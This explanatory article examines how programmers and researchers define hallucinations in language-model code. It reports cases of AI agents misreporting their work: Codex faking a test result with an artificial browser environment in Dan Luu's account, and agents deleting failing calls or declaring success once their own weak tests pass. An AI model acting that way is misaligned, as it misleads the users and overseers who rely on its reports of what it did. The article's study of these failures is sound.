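# What counts as a hallucination in code written by language models

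## Specifications, checks and what a passed check tells you

In artificial intelligence, a hallucination is output that looks plausible but is false or unfounded, such as a citation to a paper nobody wrote. Language models, the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, also write computer programs, and people use the word for failures in that code too, but disagree about which failures count. The narrow definition covers only references to, or statements about, things that do not exist, such as a call to a function that no library contains. The broad definition covers any plausible output that fails to meet the request, including code that runs without errors but gives wrong results.

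Programmers can check code with automatic tools, which readers of ordinary prose mostly lack. Whether passing means that code is sound, and failing means that it is hallucinated, depends on what the tools examine and how often they err.

### How a model writes code

A language model writes both code and prose as a series of tokens, short pieces of text (a word, part of a word, a bracket) from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software around it uses these probabilities to pick one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Nothing in this process runs the program or checks whether a function exists, so the model can produce a real function name or a likely-sounding invented one. Comments, the plain-language notes programmers leave in code, are generated the same way, and nothing forces them to agree with the code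 they describe.

A coding agent lets a language model use tools. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The model receives the user's request as part of a prompt and produces either a final message or a tool call, such as a command to run. If it produces a command, the surrounding software runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model produces a final message. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, an agent told to fix failing tests typically runs the tests, reads the errors, searches for the relevant files, reads and edits them, and runs the tests again.

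When an agent calls a function that does not exist, the error message goes into its next prompt, so it can find out about the mistake. But in the simplest kind of loop, according to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, work ends when the model judges that it has completed the task or needs more context. Every turn in Codex ends with a message to the user, and Bolin's example is "I added the architecture.md you asked for". The user therefore receives both code and a statement about the code, and the tests directly check only the code.

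### Specifications and checks

A specification is what the code is supposed to do and be, whether someone has written it down or only has it in mind. Researchers often use a narrower definition. *Beyond Functional Correctness* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) defines a requirement as the task description in the user's prompt, which has the advantage of being written down. The wider definition is closer to what users complain about, because they rarely write down basic expectations, such as that a program should not delete their files.

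A compiler translates source code into runnable form and rejects code that breaks the rules of the language. A type checker, often part of a compiler, verifies that a program uses each value only in ways its type allows. For example, it would reject code that divides a date by a customer's name. A linter scans code, without running it, for a fixed list of patterns that suggest a fault, such as an unused variable.

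A test suite is used by running the code. It is a set of inputs, each with a rule, called an oracle, for judging the program's output. For a program that keeps a waiting line, one test might put in 1, 2 and 3, with an oracle that accepts only 1, 2 and 3 in that order. Such tests check what comes out of a program and not how it works inside, which *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a study of drawing many answers from one model, calls a black-box approach.

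Any of these checks can accept an incorrect program (a false pass) or reject a correct one (a false rejection).

### A queue that works

Suppose a user asks a model for a queue in Python, built as a linked list, with constant-time removal. A queue hands items back in the order they arrived. In a linked list each item sits in its own small container, a node, which also records where to find the next node. To remove the front item, the program only has to note that the line now starts one node later, and this takes the same time whether the queue holds ten items or ten million. That is what "constant-time" means. The model returns the following:

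```python
class LinkedQueue:
    """First-in, first-out queue built as a linked list.

    Adding and removing an item both take constant time.
    """

    def __init__(self):
        self._nodes = []            # chain of linked nodes

    def enqueue(self, item):
        self._nodes.append(item)    # link a new node at the tail

    def dequeue(self):
        if not self._nodes:
            raise IndexError("queue is empty")
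        return self._nodes.pop(0)   # unlink the head node
```

The code runs, returns items in the right order, and raises a sensible error when the queue is empty. Its names and comments are tidy. However, it contains no nodes. The square brackets create a Python list, which the Python Wiki explains is an array internally. The items are stored side by side in one block, so deleting one near the front means moving every item after it.

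One can argue either way about whether this program is correct and whether it is a hallucination. It may be good enough for someone who wanted a short queue for a small script, but someone who explicitly asked for a linked list did not get one. Every function the program calls exists, including `append` and `pop`. But the comments describe a chain of nodes that is nowhere in the file, and the narrow definition also covers statements about things that do not exist.

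### How much a passed check is worth

Whatever one decides about LinkedQueue, it has passed some checks, and one can calculate what that should be worth in general. Take a large pool of candidate programs for some task. Let *p* be the share of them that are wrong, *d* the share of the wrong ones that the check rejects, and *f* the share of the right ones that it rejects. Wrong programs that get through make up *p*(1 − *d*) of the pool, and right programs that get through make up (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*). Hence:

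chance that an accepted program is wrong = *p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

In an invented set of 1,000 programs, 400 are wrong, so *p* = 0.4, and the check never rejects a correct program, so *f* = 0. A check with *d* = 0.1 removes 40 of the wrong programs and accepts the other 960, of which 360 are wrong. That is 37.5%, only slightly below the 40% before the check. A check with *d* = 0.8 accepts 680 programs, of which 80 are wrong, or about 12%. The table also varies *p* and *f*.

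| Share wrong before the check (*p*) | Wrong ones rejected (*d*) | Right ones rejected (*f*) | Share wrong among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 37.5% |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 | 11.8% |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0 | 2.2% |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 44.4% |

*All figures are illustrative.*

The last two rows use the same check, but a program that passes it is wrong about one time in 45 when it comes from the strong model and nearly one time in two when it comes from the weak one. The chance that a program is wrong after passing its tests therefore also depends on how often such programs are wrong to begin with.

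False rejections matter less, but in the third row they still raise the share of wrong programs from 12% to 16%, because they remove some of the right ones. They also occur in practice. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), a study in which coding agents revived old software, reports an audit of its own test material that found 28 defects, of which 24 caused false rejections and 2 caused false passes. In all but one case, the researchers had at first blamed the model. These counts don't give a value for *f* or *d*, but they are a good reason not to assume that *f* is zero.

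Running several checks helps only to the extent that they catch different errors. Two independent checks that each reject half of the wrong programs together reject three quarters of them, but if both reject the same half, the second adds nothing. Iyengar (2026) reports in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* that real checks tend to miss the same wrong answers, since an answer plausible enough to get past one judge is likely to get past the next.

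Trying again runs into a limit as well. Developers often have a model generate candidates until one passes. Iyengar derives the success rate for a system that draws *N* candidates and submits one at random from those that the check accepts. If *a* is the chance that a candidate is both right and accepted, and *s* the chance that it is accepted at all, the system submits a right answer with probability

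(*a*/*s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*)

As *N* grows, the part in brackets approaches 1 and *a*/*s* does not change. That ratio is the share of accepted programs that are right, which is one minus the result of the earlier formula. With *p* = 0.4, *f* = 0 and *d* = 0.8, one candidate gives a 60% chance of a right answer, two give 79%, and no number of candidates gives more than about 88%. With *d* = 0.1, one candidate still gives 60%, but the limit is 62.5%. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) concluded that if a strong model's single attempt is right more often than a weak model's accepted programs are, no amount of retrying lets the weak model catch up.

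The calculation treats candidates for a task as independent draws with one fixed error rate, but tasks differ a great deal. Iyengar gives an example from mathematics. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, solves problems in one benchmark 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, it would solve 96% of them at least once in ten tries. It actually solves 61%, because it almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. On hard tasks *p* is high, so a passed check gives the least assurance that the code is correct. The calculation also doesn't account for a coding agent revising its code in response to the check's output. A value of *d* measured on first attempts may not hold for these later drafts.

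None of the three quantities is defined until someone decides what "wrong" means. LinkedQueue is correct if the specification is "returns items in order of arrival", and the test gave the right result by accepting it. If the specification includes "is a linked list", the same result is a false pass, and a test suite that checks only the order of the items will never reject a program whose only fault is that it isn't a linked list.

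### Where the word came from

Programmers took the word "hallucination" from research on generated text, where it already had more than one meaning. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) traces it to computer vision, where it had a positive sense and meant filling in convincing detail that a blurred image lacked. Researchers on text generation used it for a fault instead. In psychology, a hallucination is an unreal perception that feels real, and Ji, Lee and colleagues compare this to text that reads fluently and appears to have a basis when it does not. The definition they call standard is content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content".

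That definition assumes a source. In early work, the source was the sentence to be translated or the document to be summarized. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) took 500 BBC news articles and had people mark every part of a one-sentence summary that the article did not support. More than 70% of the summaries contained at least one such part. A model's summary of an article about Zac Goldsmith's candidacy for mayor of London placed the election in 2016. The year is correct, but it counts as a hallucination under this definition because the article never mentions it.

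Because of such cases, Maynez and colleagues separate faithfulness (agreement with the source) from factuality (agreement with the world). In their data, unfaithful text was mostly also false, including over 90% of the material that models had added from outside the article. They were willing to accept hallucinations that were factual and improved the summary, but noted that the field had no consensus on this.

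Many questions put to chatbots come without a source document, so definitions of hallucination became less tied to one. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, kept both ideas but widened faithfulness to include following the user's instructions and staying self-consistent. In one of their examples, a user asks a model to translate "What is the capital of France?" into Spanish, and the model replies that the capital of France is Paris. The reply is true, but it counts as a faithfulness hallucination because the user asked for a translation. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) still sorts hallucinations under the same two headings.

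Researchers and practitioners do not agree on what "hallucination" means. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a 2024 audit of 103 publications and a survey of 171 practitioners, which found that the definition varied from one user of the term to the next. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model reads a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and is asked where he lives. If it answers that he is fictional and has no real address, a researcher on summarization could mark the answer as a hallucination, while one who works on general question answering could mark it as correct. The paper proposes that every evaluation state its reference, meaning what the evaluation treats as true and which source takes priority when sources conflict. An output then hallucinates if it makes at least one claim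 that is false by that reference.

Research on code adopted both meanings of "hallucination". In *Beyond Functional Correctness*, Liu and colleagues use "faithfulness hallucination" for generated code that conflicts with the request or the surrounding code, and "knowledge hallucination" for generated code that conflicts with facts about the world.

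## The programmers' dispute over what to call a hallucination

Programmers who use language models at work have also argued about the word "hallucination", mostly on blogs and on Hacker News, a forum popular with software developers. Few of them start from the research definitions. They want to know how much to worry about the rest of a model's code when the model has just invented a function.

### Invented names as the harmless kind

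On 2 March 2025 the programmer Simon Willison published *Hallucinations in code are the least dangerous form of LLM mistakes* (an LLM is a large language model). He was answering developers who had seen a model invent a method or a software library and had lost confidence in it for coding. Willison calls these inventions "hallucinations" and treats bugs and other mistakes as a separate issue. An invented method does little harm, he argues, because the program stops with an error as soon as someone runs it. The developer can fix the mistake or paste the error back to the model, and a coding agent does this by itself. A false claim in prose triggers no error, so a reader has to notice it and then look it up.

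He worries about the mistakes that a compiler or interpreter (such as the program that runs Python code) does not catch, which he says "happen all the time". Generated code usually has good names and convincing comments, which can give people false confidence in it. He recommends using the program by hand and watching it work, because neither careful review nor a comprehensive test suite proves that it does the right thing.

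Thomas Ptacek went further in *My AI Skeptic Friends Are All Nuts* (2 June 2025), an essay on the blog of the cloud company Fly.io. He wrote that serious users no longer copy code out of a chat window but use agents, which lint, compile and run tests, and so correct made-up functions on their own. Ptacek called hallucination "(more or less) a solved problem" and said that if it still bothers programmers, the fault lies with their programming language. He conceded that it probably still matters in some environments.

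Ptacek's claim applies to agents, not to models working without tools. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) found that five models without tools still invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned. The claim also covers only invented names, and in the same essay Ptacek says he reads generated code line by line and edits almost everything his preferred model writes before adding it to a project.

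### The replies

Chris Krycho answered Willison within about a week, in *Yes, Hallucinations are the “Least Dangerous”—Exactly* (2025). He agrees that invented names are the least dangerous errors but draws the opposite conclusion about how to respond to them. Whether a function exists is about the easiest thing to get right, and a tool can check it without running the program. If models get even that wrong, Krycho writes, "they will certainly get other, subtler things wrong as well". In his view, the developers who lost confidence reacted sensibly, and Willison is productive with these tools because he learned the same lesson.

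Programmers discussed the definition in a Hacker News thread in late June 2025, under a link to a research paper on hallucinations in practical code generation. Willison commented that invented code hardly matters now that agents find the error themselves. A commenter called imiric replied that many hallucinations produce no error, and that the code may instead do something the user never asked for or open a security hole. imiric later added that models also invent requirements and fixes for bugs that don't exist, in code that compiles and runs.

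*Confident and Wrong* (2026) describes a similar case. Astropy, a Python library for astronomers, was silently converting one kind of data to another when a user added it to a table. The correct fix was to remove the conversion, a change of four lines. In all five runs, Claude instead read the task as a request to keep the old behavior and add a warning that it would change. It took 30 to 50 steps each time and submitted all five attempts, none of which fixed the bug. GPT-5 misread the task the same way and also failed five times out of five. The warning used a real Python feature, so a search for invented names would have found nothing wrong.

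Another commenter, lelele, sided with Willison and asked how hallucinations could fail to cause an error if they are things like nonexistent functions and classes. But plausibilitious thought this showed what was wrong with the word, because it makes it sound as if models only make mistakes "in a neatly verifiable manner".

### How much of this is about the word

Much of the disagreement was about what the word meant. Willison agreed that a compiler won't catch hallucinations if the word means "any mistakes at all", and that no tool can be trusted to cover every real use of a program. imiric agreed that sending an error back to the model might fix it. When a commenter called mucha asked how existing systems catch hallucinated task requirements, Willison answered, "They don't", as he had been talking about hallucinations in generated code.

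Imiric also did not want to call every mistake a hallucination, and accepted ordinary bugs to a certain extent, as from human programmers. Imiric used the word for fabricated output "that isn't grounded in reality", and a model can fabricate a requirement as easily as a function name. This definition is narrower than the broad one because it excludes errors such as a loop that runs once too often, where the code fails the request but the model has not made anything up. Some researchers now draw a similar line. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), for example, separates ungrounded code from ordinary error.

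Willison's wording also covers more than function names. He speaks of a model inventing "a completely untrue fact", and the comments in LinkedQueue, which describe nodes that aren't there, seem to fit. Running LinkedQueue will never expose them, because Python ignores comments. His claim that running code exposes hallucinations is therefore true only of names in code that actually runs. Python looks up a method when it reaches the line that calls it, so an invented method in a rarely used branch can go unnoticed for months. The commenter HarHarVeryFunny made a related point in the thread, that few people test every line they write. Willison replied that testing every line separates excellent professionals from everybody else.

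Willison has also used the word more loosely. In December 2024, on his blog, he applied it to a Google search summary that described a sequel to the film *Encanto* as real. Google's model had taken the sequel from a fan-fiction site, and readers objected that it had only summarized its source. He accepted this but still called the summary a hallucination of Google's system as a whole. In September 2025 he approvingly quoted the writer Mike Caulfield's complaint that people now call any error a hallucination, which had left the term "nearly worthless".

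Even under the narrow definition, whether something counts as a hallucination depends on what exists at the time, so the label need not pick out any special process in the model. Steve Yegge, who wrote Beads, a command-line tool for coding agents, explained in January 2026 that he had made it easier for them to use by watching which commands they guessed and adding those commands to the program, until nearly every guess was correct. An agent that typed one of these commands was hallucinating only if he had not yet added it.

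### Whether the errors share a cause

The two sides do disagree about what process produces these errors, which is a question of fact. Krycho calls "hallucination" misleading because it suggests that a model does something different when it is wrong than when it is right. HarHarVeryFunny proposed that the model must always produce some next word, and that it produces the least bad option when nothing in its training data fits closely. The result might be a function that doesn't exist or a whole chunk of bad code. imiric also thought that most silent errors come from the same problem as invented names, and that only a change in how the models are built would remove it.

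A model generates correct and incorrect code by the same procedure, so the procedure can't explain why one program is wrong and another right. To show that the two kinds of error have a common cause, researchers would have to find a condition in the model or the prompt that produces both, then change it and see both become rarer.

Willison's advice for avoiding invented names suggests that they have a separate cause. He recommends using a model with better training data for the platform, putting a few dozen lines of example code in the prompt, or choosing a library that has been around for a while. These all make up for missing knowledge about a library, but would do little to prevent a misread request like the Astropy one. One could test this by giving models the right documentation and counting both kinds of error. If invented names become less common and silent errors don't, the causes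 are at least partly separate.

Some early evidence from inside the models suggests that missing knowledge does not explain all invented names either. Python programs import the image library OpenCV under the name `cv2`, but a model may write `opencv` instead. *From Observation to Explanation* (2026) attributes such naming errors to "context-dependent retrieval circuits", parts of the network that fetch a name according to the surrounding text, and not to gaps in the model's knowledge. This finding does not link invented names to silent errors, though, and the experiments on larger models, of about 7 billion parameters, are still only planned.

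*Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) looks for signs of uncertainty in a model's internal state that would flag both code that fails to run and code that runs but does the wrong thing. Such a signal would be useful, but it would be weak evidence that the two kinds of error share a cause, since a hard task could make a model both uncertain and prone to several unrelated mistakes. The paper also describes "hallucination snowballing", in which a model commits to an early error and then makes further errors consistent with it. An invented function could cause faulty logic in this way, which would connect the two errors.

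### What an invented name predicts

Even without a common cause, Krycho's argument holds if models that invent names also make subtler mistakes, and there is good evidence across models that they do. *Importing Phantoms* (2025) compared how often models invented packages with their scores on HumanEval, a benchmark that uses tests to judge short Python functions. The correlation was −0.79, so models that invented more packages also tended to write more functions that failed. The paper reports this relationship only for HumanEval, not for MBPP, the other coding benchmark it used.

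A developer looking at one program has a different problem. The model is already chosen, and what matters is whether an invented name in this program makes other faults in it more likely. Difficulty alone could produce such a link. Suppose that half of a model's tasks are easy and half are hard, and that on each kind of task the two errors are independent:

| Task | Chance of an invented name | Chance of a silent error |
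|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2% | 10% |
| Hard | 20% | 50% |

*All figures are illustrative.*

Of the programs with an invented name, 46% also have a silent error, compared with 28% of the programs without an invented name. An invented name is a useful warning here only because it suggests that the task was hard, so a developer who already knows this learns nothing more from it. To find out whether real models behave this way, researchers could run a model on the same task many times, correct only the invented names, and compare how often the corrected programs and the others fail tests the model has not seen.

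Krycho doesn't claim that the absence of invented names shows anything. In January 2026 Jamie Twiss argued in the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* that coding assistants were moving from obvious failures to silent ones. According to hapticpaper's summary, *AI coding assistants are getting worse* (2026), Twiss asked several versions of ChatGPT to fix a program that referred to a column missing from its data, a problem that no change to the code could properly fix. The older versions mostly pointed out the missing column or added defensive checks, and Twiss gave the newer versions' answers as an example of silent failure. The test was small and the models have since changed a great deal, but it shows how the number of visible errors could fall without the code getting any better.

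Invented names are harder to use as a warning when an agent writes the code, because the agent usually removes them before anyone sees it. Ptacek says users will notice this only if they watch the agent's log, which he advises against. If Krycho is right, users who follow that advice miss useful information. A tool could still count the invented names in the log and suggest closer review where there are many.

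### Looping until the code runs

imiric asked how Willison could know that a model's fix would not contain new hallucinations. "Keep looping and fixing until the code runs," he replied. imiric's experience was of getting stuck, with each fix bringing in something else that didn't exist. The blogger Ludicity, in *Contra Ptacek's Terrible Article On AI* (2025), quotes a developer whose agent had spent five hours on errors in unit tests (tests of small parts of a program) without fixing them. Such failures waste time, but nobody mistakes them for success. In *Confident and Wrong*, Gemini used up its limit of 250 steps on one task in all five runs, reading the same files over and over without editing anything. It submitted nothing, and the paper calls this kind of failure costly but honest.

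It is worse when the loop ends with the fault still there. Suppose a model writes a call to an invented function that is supposed to check a customer's credit. The error message shows only that the function doesn't exist. The agent can write a proper credit check or delete the call, and the program will run either way. If the agent deletes the call, an obvious error is replaced by a missing credit check, which no compiler will detect. In early 2026, a Hacker News commenter called pornel complained of a similar problem on a larger scale, in which agents that start with a poor approach keep adding workarounds to it.

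An agent can also produce false evidence that it has succeeded. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Dan Luu (2026) describes asking OpenAI's Codex in 2025 which change to a program had introduced a bug. Codex gave several wrong answers, then named a plausible change and reported that a test confirmed it. Luu asked for a video, which showed the feature working before the change and failing after it. When he checked by hand, he found that Codex had built an artificial browser environment to fake the result.

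In *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes* (2026), Willison dates a turning point in coding models to November 2025, so earlier complaints may be out of date. Studies from late 2026 still find the problem those complaints describe. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten agents requests drawn from 140 real software projects. The agents completed 95% of the requests when given them one at a time, but only 51% in chains of 20, where each request built on the last. They stopped once their own tests passed, and when those tests had missed a mistake, the next request failed about twice as often. Agent-written code that had been properly checked was nearly as good a base for further work as human code.

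In *FeatureArc* (2026), another benchmark of successive changes, agents failed the hidden tests for a new feature at 1,304 stages. At 236 of these, or 18%, the hidden tests would not compile against the agent's code, often because something they needed was missing or had the wrong type. At the other 82%, the tests compiled but the code gave wrong results, which is the kind of failure both Willison and imiric would expect to be most common. After a failed stage, agents did not notice the earlier error 94.9% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 used about 15% of its tool calls for testing after failed stages, the same share as after passed ones.

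These results show that loops leave many faults in place, but they don't measure how often a loop turns a visible fault into a hidden one. Measuring that would require following each invented name from the first draft to the last and checking with independent tests whether its replacement does the intended job.

### Who does the checking

In 2025 Willison and Ptacek both held developers responsible for testing and reviewing the code that models write. imiric doubted that many would do it, because the work is hard and often dull, and people were already releasing software they had barely looked at. imiric also argued that having agents write the tests would not solve the problem, since tests are code too and can have the same faults.

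Willison has since changed his practice without giving up the principle. In October 2025 he wrote that knowing when not to review every line was perhaps a key skill, and that this felt "deeply uncomfortable". In March 2026 he was still telling developers not to send colleagues code they hadn't reviewed themselves. Two months later, in *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I’d like* (2026), he admitted that he no longer read every line even of his production code. He compared this to using another team's image-resizing service, whose code he would read only if something went wrong. But Claude Code, unlike a human team, has no reputation to lose, and he worried that each success would make him more likely to trust it at the wrong moment. By August 2026 he was saying that the main skill was giving clear instructions and verifying the result, and that reading every line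 had never been the most effective check.

Companies that rely on agents have moved in the same direction. Boris Cherny of Anthropic, whom Willison quoted in September 2026, said that production code written by Claude should meet a higher standard than code written by humans. He listed the automatic checks Anthropic uses, including lint rules, tests, security reviews and fuzzers, which run code on many generated inputs to look for failures.

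Luu makes the strongest case for doing without human review. He spent about a decade at Centaur, a processor company where colleagues did not review code by default. About 1,000 machines generated and ran tests around the clock for about 20 designers and 20 test engineers, and the company shipped fewer than one significant user-visible bug a year. But people wrote that code, and specialists designed the tests. Luu finds that models write poor tests by default and says that their fuzzers miss basic cases unless someone directs them. Agents don't make up for weak tests by reviewing the code either, since Cuadron and Gupta found that they could not catch their own missed mistakes that way. A fair comparison would randomly assign changes in one project to human review, heavy automated testing or both, and count the faults that users later ran into.

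## How researchers define code hallucination

Researchers write down their definitions of code hallucination, which Willison, Krycho and imiric mostly did not, but they disagree just as widely. The broadest definitions count any defect in generated code as a hallucination, even a useless line in a program that works, while the narrowest require the model to have made something up. The field is young. *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (Gao, Fan and colleagues, 2025) found only 5 publications on the subject from 2023 and 20 from 2024. *Hallucination in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Pavel, Zolfaghari and colleagues, 2025) noted that the field has no universally accepted scheme for sorting hallucinations into types.

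### Any defect counts

*Hallucination by Code Generation LLMs* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the broadest definition. It describes hallucinations as code that is "nonsensical, logically flawed, or unfaithful to the given task description", and sorts them into four groups. Syntactic hallucinations break the grammar of the programming language or are incomplete. Runtime hallucinations have valid grammar but crash, for example because the model misused a library. Functional correctness hallucinations run to the end but do the wrong thing. Code quality hallucinations may do the right thing, but waste memory, create a security vulnerability or contain clutter that makes the program hard to maintain. An earlier paper, *CodeMirage* (Agarwal, Pei and colleagues, 2024), used a similar definition that included security vulnerabilities and memory leaks.

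Lee and colleagues classify hallucinations by the observable error, not its cause. They argue that this makes the classification objective regardless of the model's design or training data, but in practice it still leaves room for interpretation. Pavel and colleagues applied the same groups to programs that models wrote to turn off a car's windshield wipers when someone opens the hood. Three of Codex's versions left the wipers on. This looks like a functional correctness error, but Pavel and colleagues classified it as library misuse, which belongs to the runtime group. They seem to have classified the failure by its cause rather than by the observable error.

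### Code that fails its task

Voronkova, Trofimov and colleagues (2026), in *CodeTD*, use a somewhat narrower definition that leaves out clutter and counts code as a hallucination only if it does not solve the problem in the prompt. Their tool measures how strongly a model links the tokens of its program to those of the request, and uses this to predict whether the program is correct. To train it, they label every program that fails its tests as a hallucination. They say that what matters in practice is detecting incorrect code "regardless of the root cause".

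Tian, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *CodeHalu*, define hallucinations as code that is "syntactically correct or even semantically plausible" but cannot run as expected or does not meet the requirements. They reason that code exists to solve problems and has value only when it runs and passes tests. So they run each program on test cases, record how it fails, and treat failures that recur across several models as common hallucinations. They found four types:

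- Mapping hallucinations confuse the type or structure of data, as when a program asks for the tenth item in a list of five.
- Naming hallucinations use variables, attributes or modules that do not exist.
- Resource hallucinations exceed a limit, such as the available memory.
- Logic hallucinations give wrong results or collapse into repetition.

Tian and colleagues also define a code error as a problem that makes a program stop executing, and say that all code errors are hallucinations. This contradicts their main definition, which requires hallucinated code to be syntactically correct. A missing bracket, for example, stops a program from running, so it is a code error and therefore a hallucination, but the main definition excludes it. Voronkova and colleagues say that the paper excludes syntax errors, while Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Static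 Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation*, say that it treats code errors as a type of hallucination. The contradiction affects few programs, because Tian and colleagues found an average syntax error rate of 0.002 in about 106,000 samples.

They defend their four types by reporting that different types rarely occur on the same task and that 16 experienced programmers rated the scheme 91% for reasonableness. The first result suggests that the types can be told apart, but it does not show that a wrong answer, an invented module and a memory overflow have enough in common to share a name.

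### What the code conflicts with

Other researchers define hallucinations by what the output contradicts, following work on generated text. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Hallucinations in Practical Code Generation*, had models write functions for existing Python projects, because most functions in real projects depend on code elsewhere in the project. They sorted the failures into conflicts with the task's requirements, with factual knowledge and with the project. In one factual conflict, a model used a `year` parameter with Python's `timedelta` function, which has no such parameter. In one project conflict, a model called `generate_default_schema`, but the project's function was named `generate_default_observer_schema_dict`.

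The requirements in Zhang and colleagues' definition include some that the user never stated, such as security, speed and good style. For example, they counted it as a hallucination when a model loaded a configuration file with `load` where the project's own programmers had used the safer `safe_load`. Their definition is therefore nearly as broad as Lee and colleagues', although it is organized differently.

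In *Beyond Functional Correctness*, Liu and colleagues use almost the same three headings but count much less as hallucination. They require an "explicit semantic conflict" between the code and an established fact, which can come from the request, the surrounding code or general knowledge. They want to keep what they see as the word's core meaning in research on text, which is a failure to retain or recall information. They therefore exclude cases where a model recalls the information correctly but reasons badly while turning it into code. Since the finished program rarely shows which of these happened, they count only conflicts that a reader can see without working anything out.

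Liu and colleagues illustrate their definition with two wrong programs for a number sequence in which item 1 should be 3. One program sets item 1 to 1, which they count as a hallucination because it directly contradicts the task. The other starts correctly but then tries to use a later item that it has not calculated yet. They call this a reasoning error, because the program follows the rule in the task and only gets the order of the steps wrong. They also exclude syntax errors and code that does only part of the job, but they count useless statements as hallucinations, even in a program that gives the right answer.

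This definition changed between versions, so papers that cite it do not all mean the same thing. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) describes an early scheme, based partly on a different set of tasks, with the headings intent-conflicting, context deviation and knowledge-conflicting. The current version has 12 specific types and is stricter, requiring an explicit conflict.

### Fabricated and unsupported elements

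Gao and colleagues use a definition closer to the everyday sense of making things up. They define hallucinated code as code that looks plausible but relies on "fabricated, non-existent, or context-unsupported elements". They class `pritn("Hello")`, written instead of `print("Hello")`, as an ordinary mistake, but count it as a hallucination when a model confidently calls `calculateSquareRoot()` and the library has no such function. But `pritn` does not exist either, and the program will stop at either call because the name is undefined. A reader can tell the two cases apart only by guessing that `pritn` is a misspelling of `print`.

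Gao and colleagues also say that models often produce hallucinations with high confidence. The evidence for this is mixed at best. Voronkova and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Jiang and colleagues that found models gave lower probabilities to hallucinated tokens than to other tokens. Code can sound confident even if the model did not assign it a high probability.

The review's categories are much wider than its definition. They include writing a bubble sort instead of a merge sort (both real ways to sort a list) and using a slow algorithm where speed matters, though neither involves anything invented. The mismatch is probably there because Gao and colleagues combined earlier schemes, including broader ones. One of their examples of faulty logic returns *x* if *x* is positive and −*x* otherwise, which correctly computes an absolute value and is wrong only if someone asked for something else.

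Miranda-Pena and colleagues consider only the use of libraries, and define a hallucination as "code that would work if imagined functions or arguments existed". They start from a textbook definition of hallucination as a response that is unfaithful to the facts of the world. For code, they take these facts to be the existing libraries, their functions and any context from the user. On this view, a syntax error is not a hallucination, because it breaks a rule of the language without misstating any facts, like a grammatical mistake in prose.

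Some researchers count hallucinations by looking for four kinds of Python error: module not found, import, attribute and type errors. This test is easy to apply but does not quite match the definition of hallucination. A program that adds a number to a piece of text also stops with a type error, even if the code contains nothing made up and only fails to convert the number.

### The perfect debugger

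In *Refusing the Impossible* (September 2026), Dasu, Kundu and Tan make a more general distinction between hallucinations and code errors. They define hallucination as ungrounded generation, in which the model introduces an entity, property or claim that does not exist or cannot hold. A code error is a defect in an otherwise grounded program. The functions and algorithm are real and the task is solvable, but the model has made a mistake in the implementation.

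One can tell an error from a hallucination by imagining a perfect debugger and asking whether it could repair the program without changing what the program is grounded in. Quicksort, for example, sorts a list by repeatedly splitting it around a chosen value. If the model puts the boundary of a split one place too far along, the debugger can move the boundary and the program is still quicksort, so this is an error. If a program imports `torchtext.secure_tokenizers`, a module that does not exist, the debugger has to replace the import, so this is a hallucination. A third program is presented as finding the factors of large numbers quickly by "Jordan-Perron breakthrough factoring". This is also a hallucination, because no such method exists and repairing the code cannot make the claim true.

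Dasu, Kundu and Tan wanted to distinguish fabrications from bugs because a test suite cannot. Earlier schemes classified the incorrect programs that models wrote for solvable tasks, where bugs and fabrications both show up as failed tests. Dasu and colleagues therefore used impossible requests, so that every attempted solution is ungrounded.

Some researchers label each hallucination in three ways. The first label records which kind of truth it violates. An absolute hallucination is false in every language and at all times, such as a program that supposedly compresses every possible file without losing information. A relative hallucination is false now but could become true, such as a reference to a package that nobody has published yet.

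The second label records how the hallucination appears in the code, based on the earliest tool that would catch it. The label is syntactic if the code breaks the grammar of the language, and semantic if the grammar is correct but the code installs, imports or calls something that doesn't exist. It is factual if the code could compile and run but a name, a comment or the accompanying explanation is false.

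The third label describes what the model does. The model may present the invention with no warning (confident fabrication), or warn that the thing may not exist and write the code anyway (hedged compliance). It may, without saying so, solve a different task or drop a constraint (task substitution), or it may produce only placeholders, repeated text or nothing (degenerate output). Dasu, Kundu and Tan consider a hallucination more severe the harder it is to detect and fix, so they rate confident fabrication as the worst behavior and factual hallucinations as the worst kind in the code.

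Dasu, Kundu and Tan take an awkward boundary case for their test from *Identifying and Mitigating API Misuse in Large Language Models* (2025). That paper uses "intent misuse" for a model's choice of a real function that is wrong for the purpose, such as an absolute-value function where the task needs the length of a vector. It reserves "hallucination" for methods and parameters that don't exist. The debugger has to replace the misused function, just as they would an invented one, even though it is real. Dasu, Kundu and Tan call it an error if the function could satisfy the request on some reading, and a hallucination if the model claims that the function does something it doesn't. The absolute-value call might therefore be an error on its own, but a hallucination if the model adds the comment "computes the vector's length".

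### Six cases

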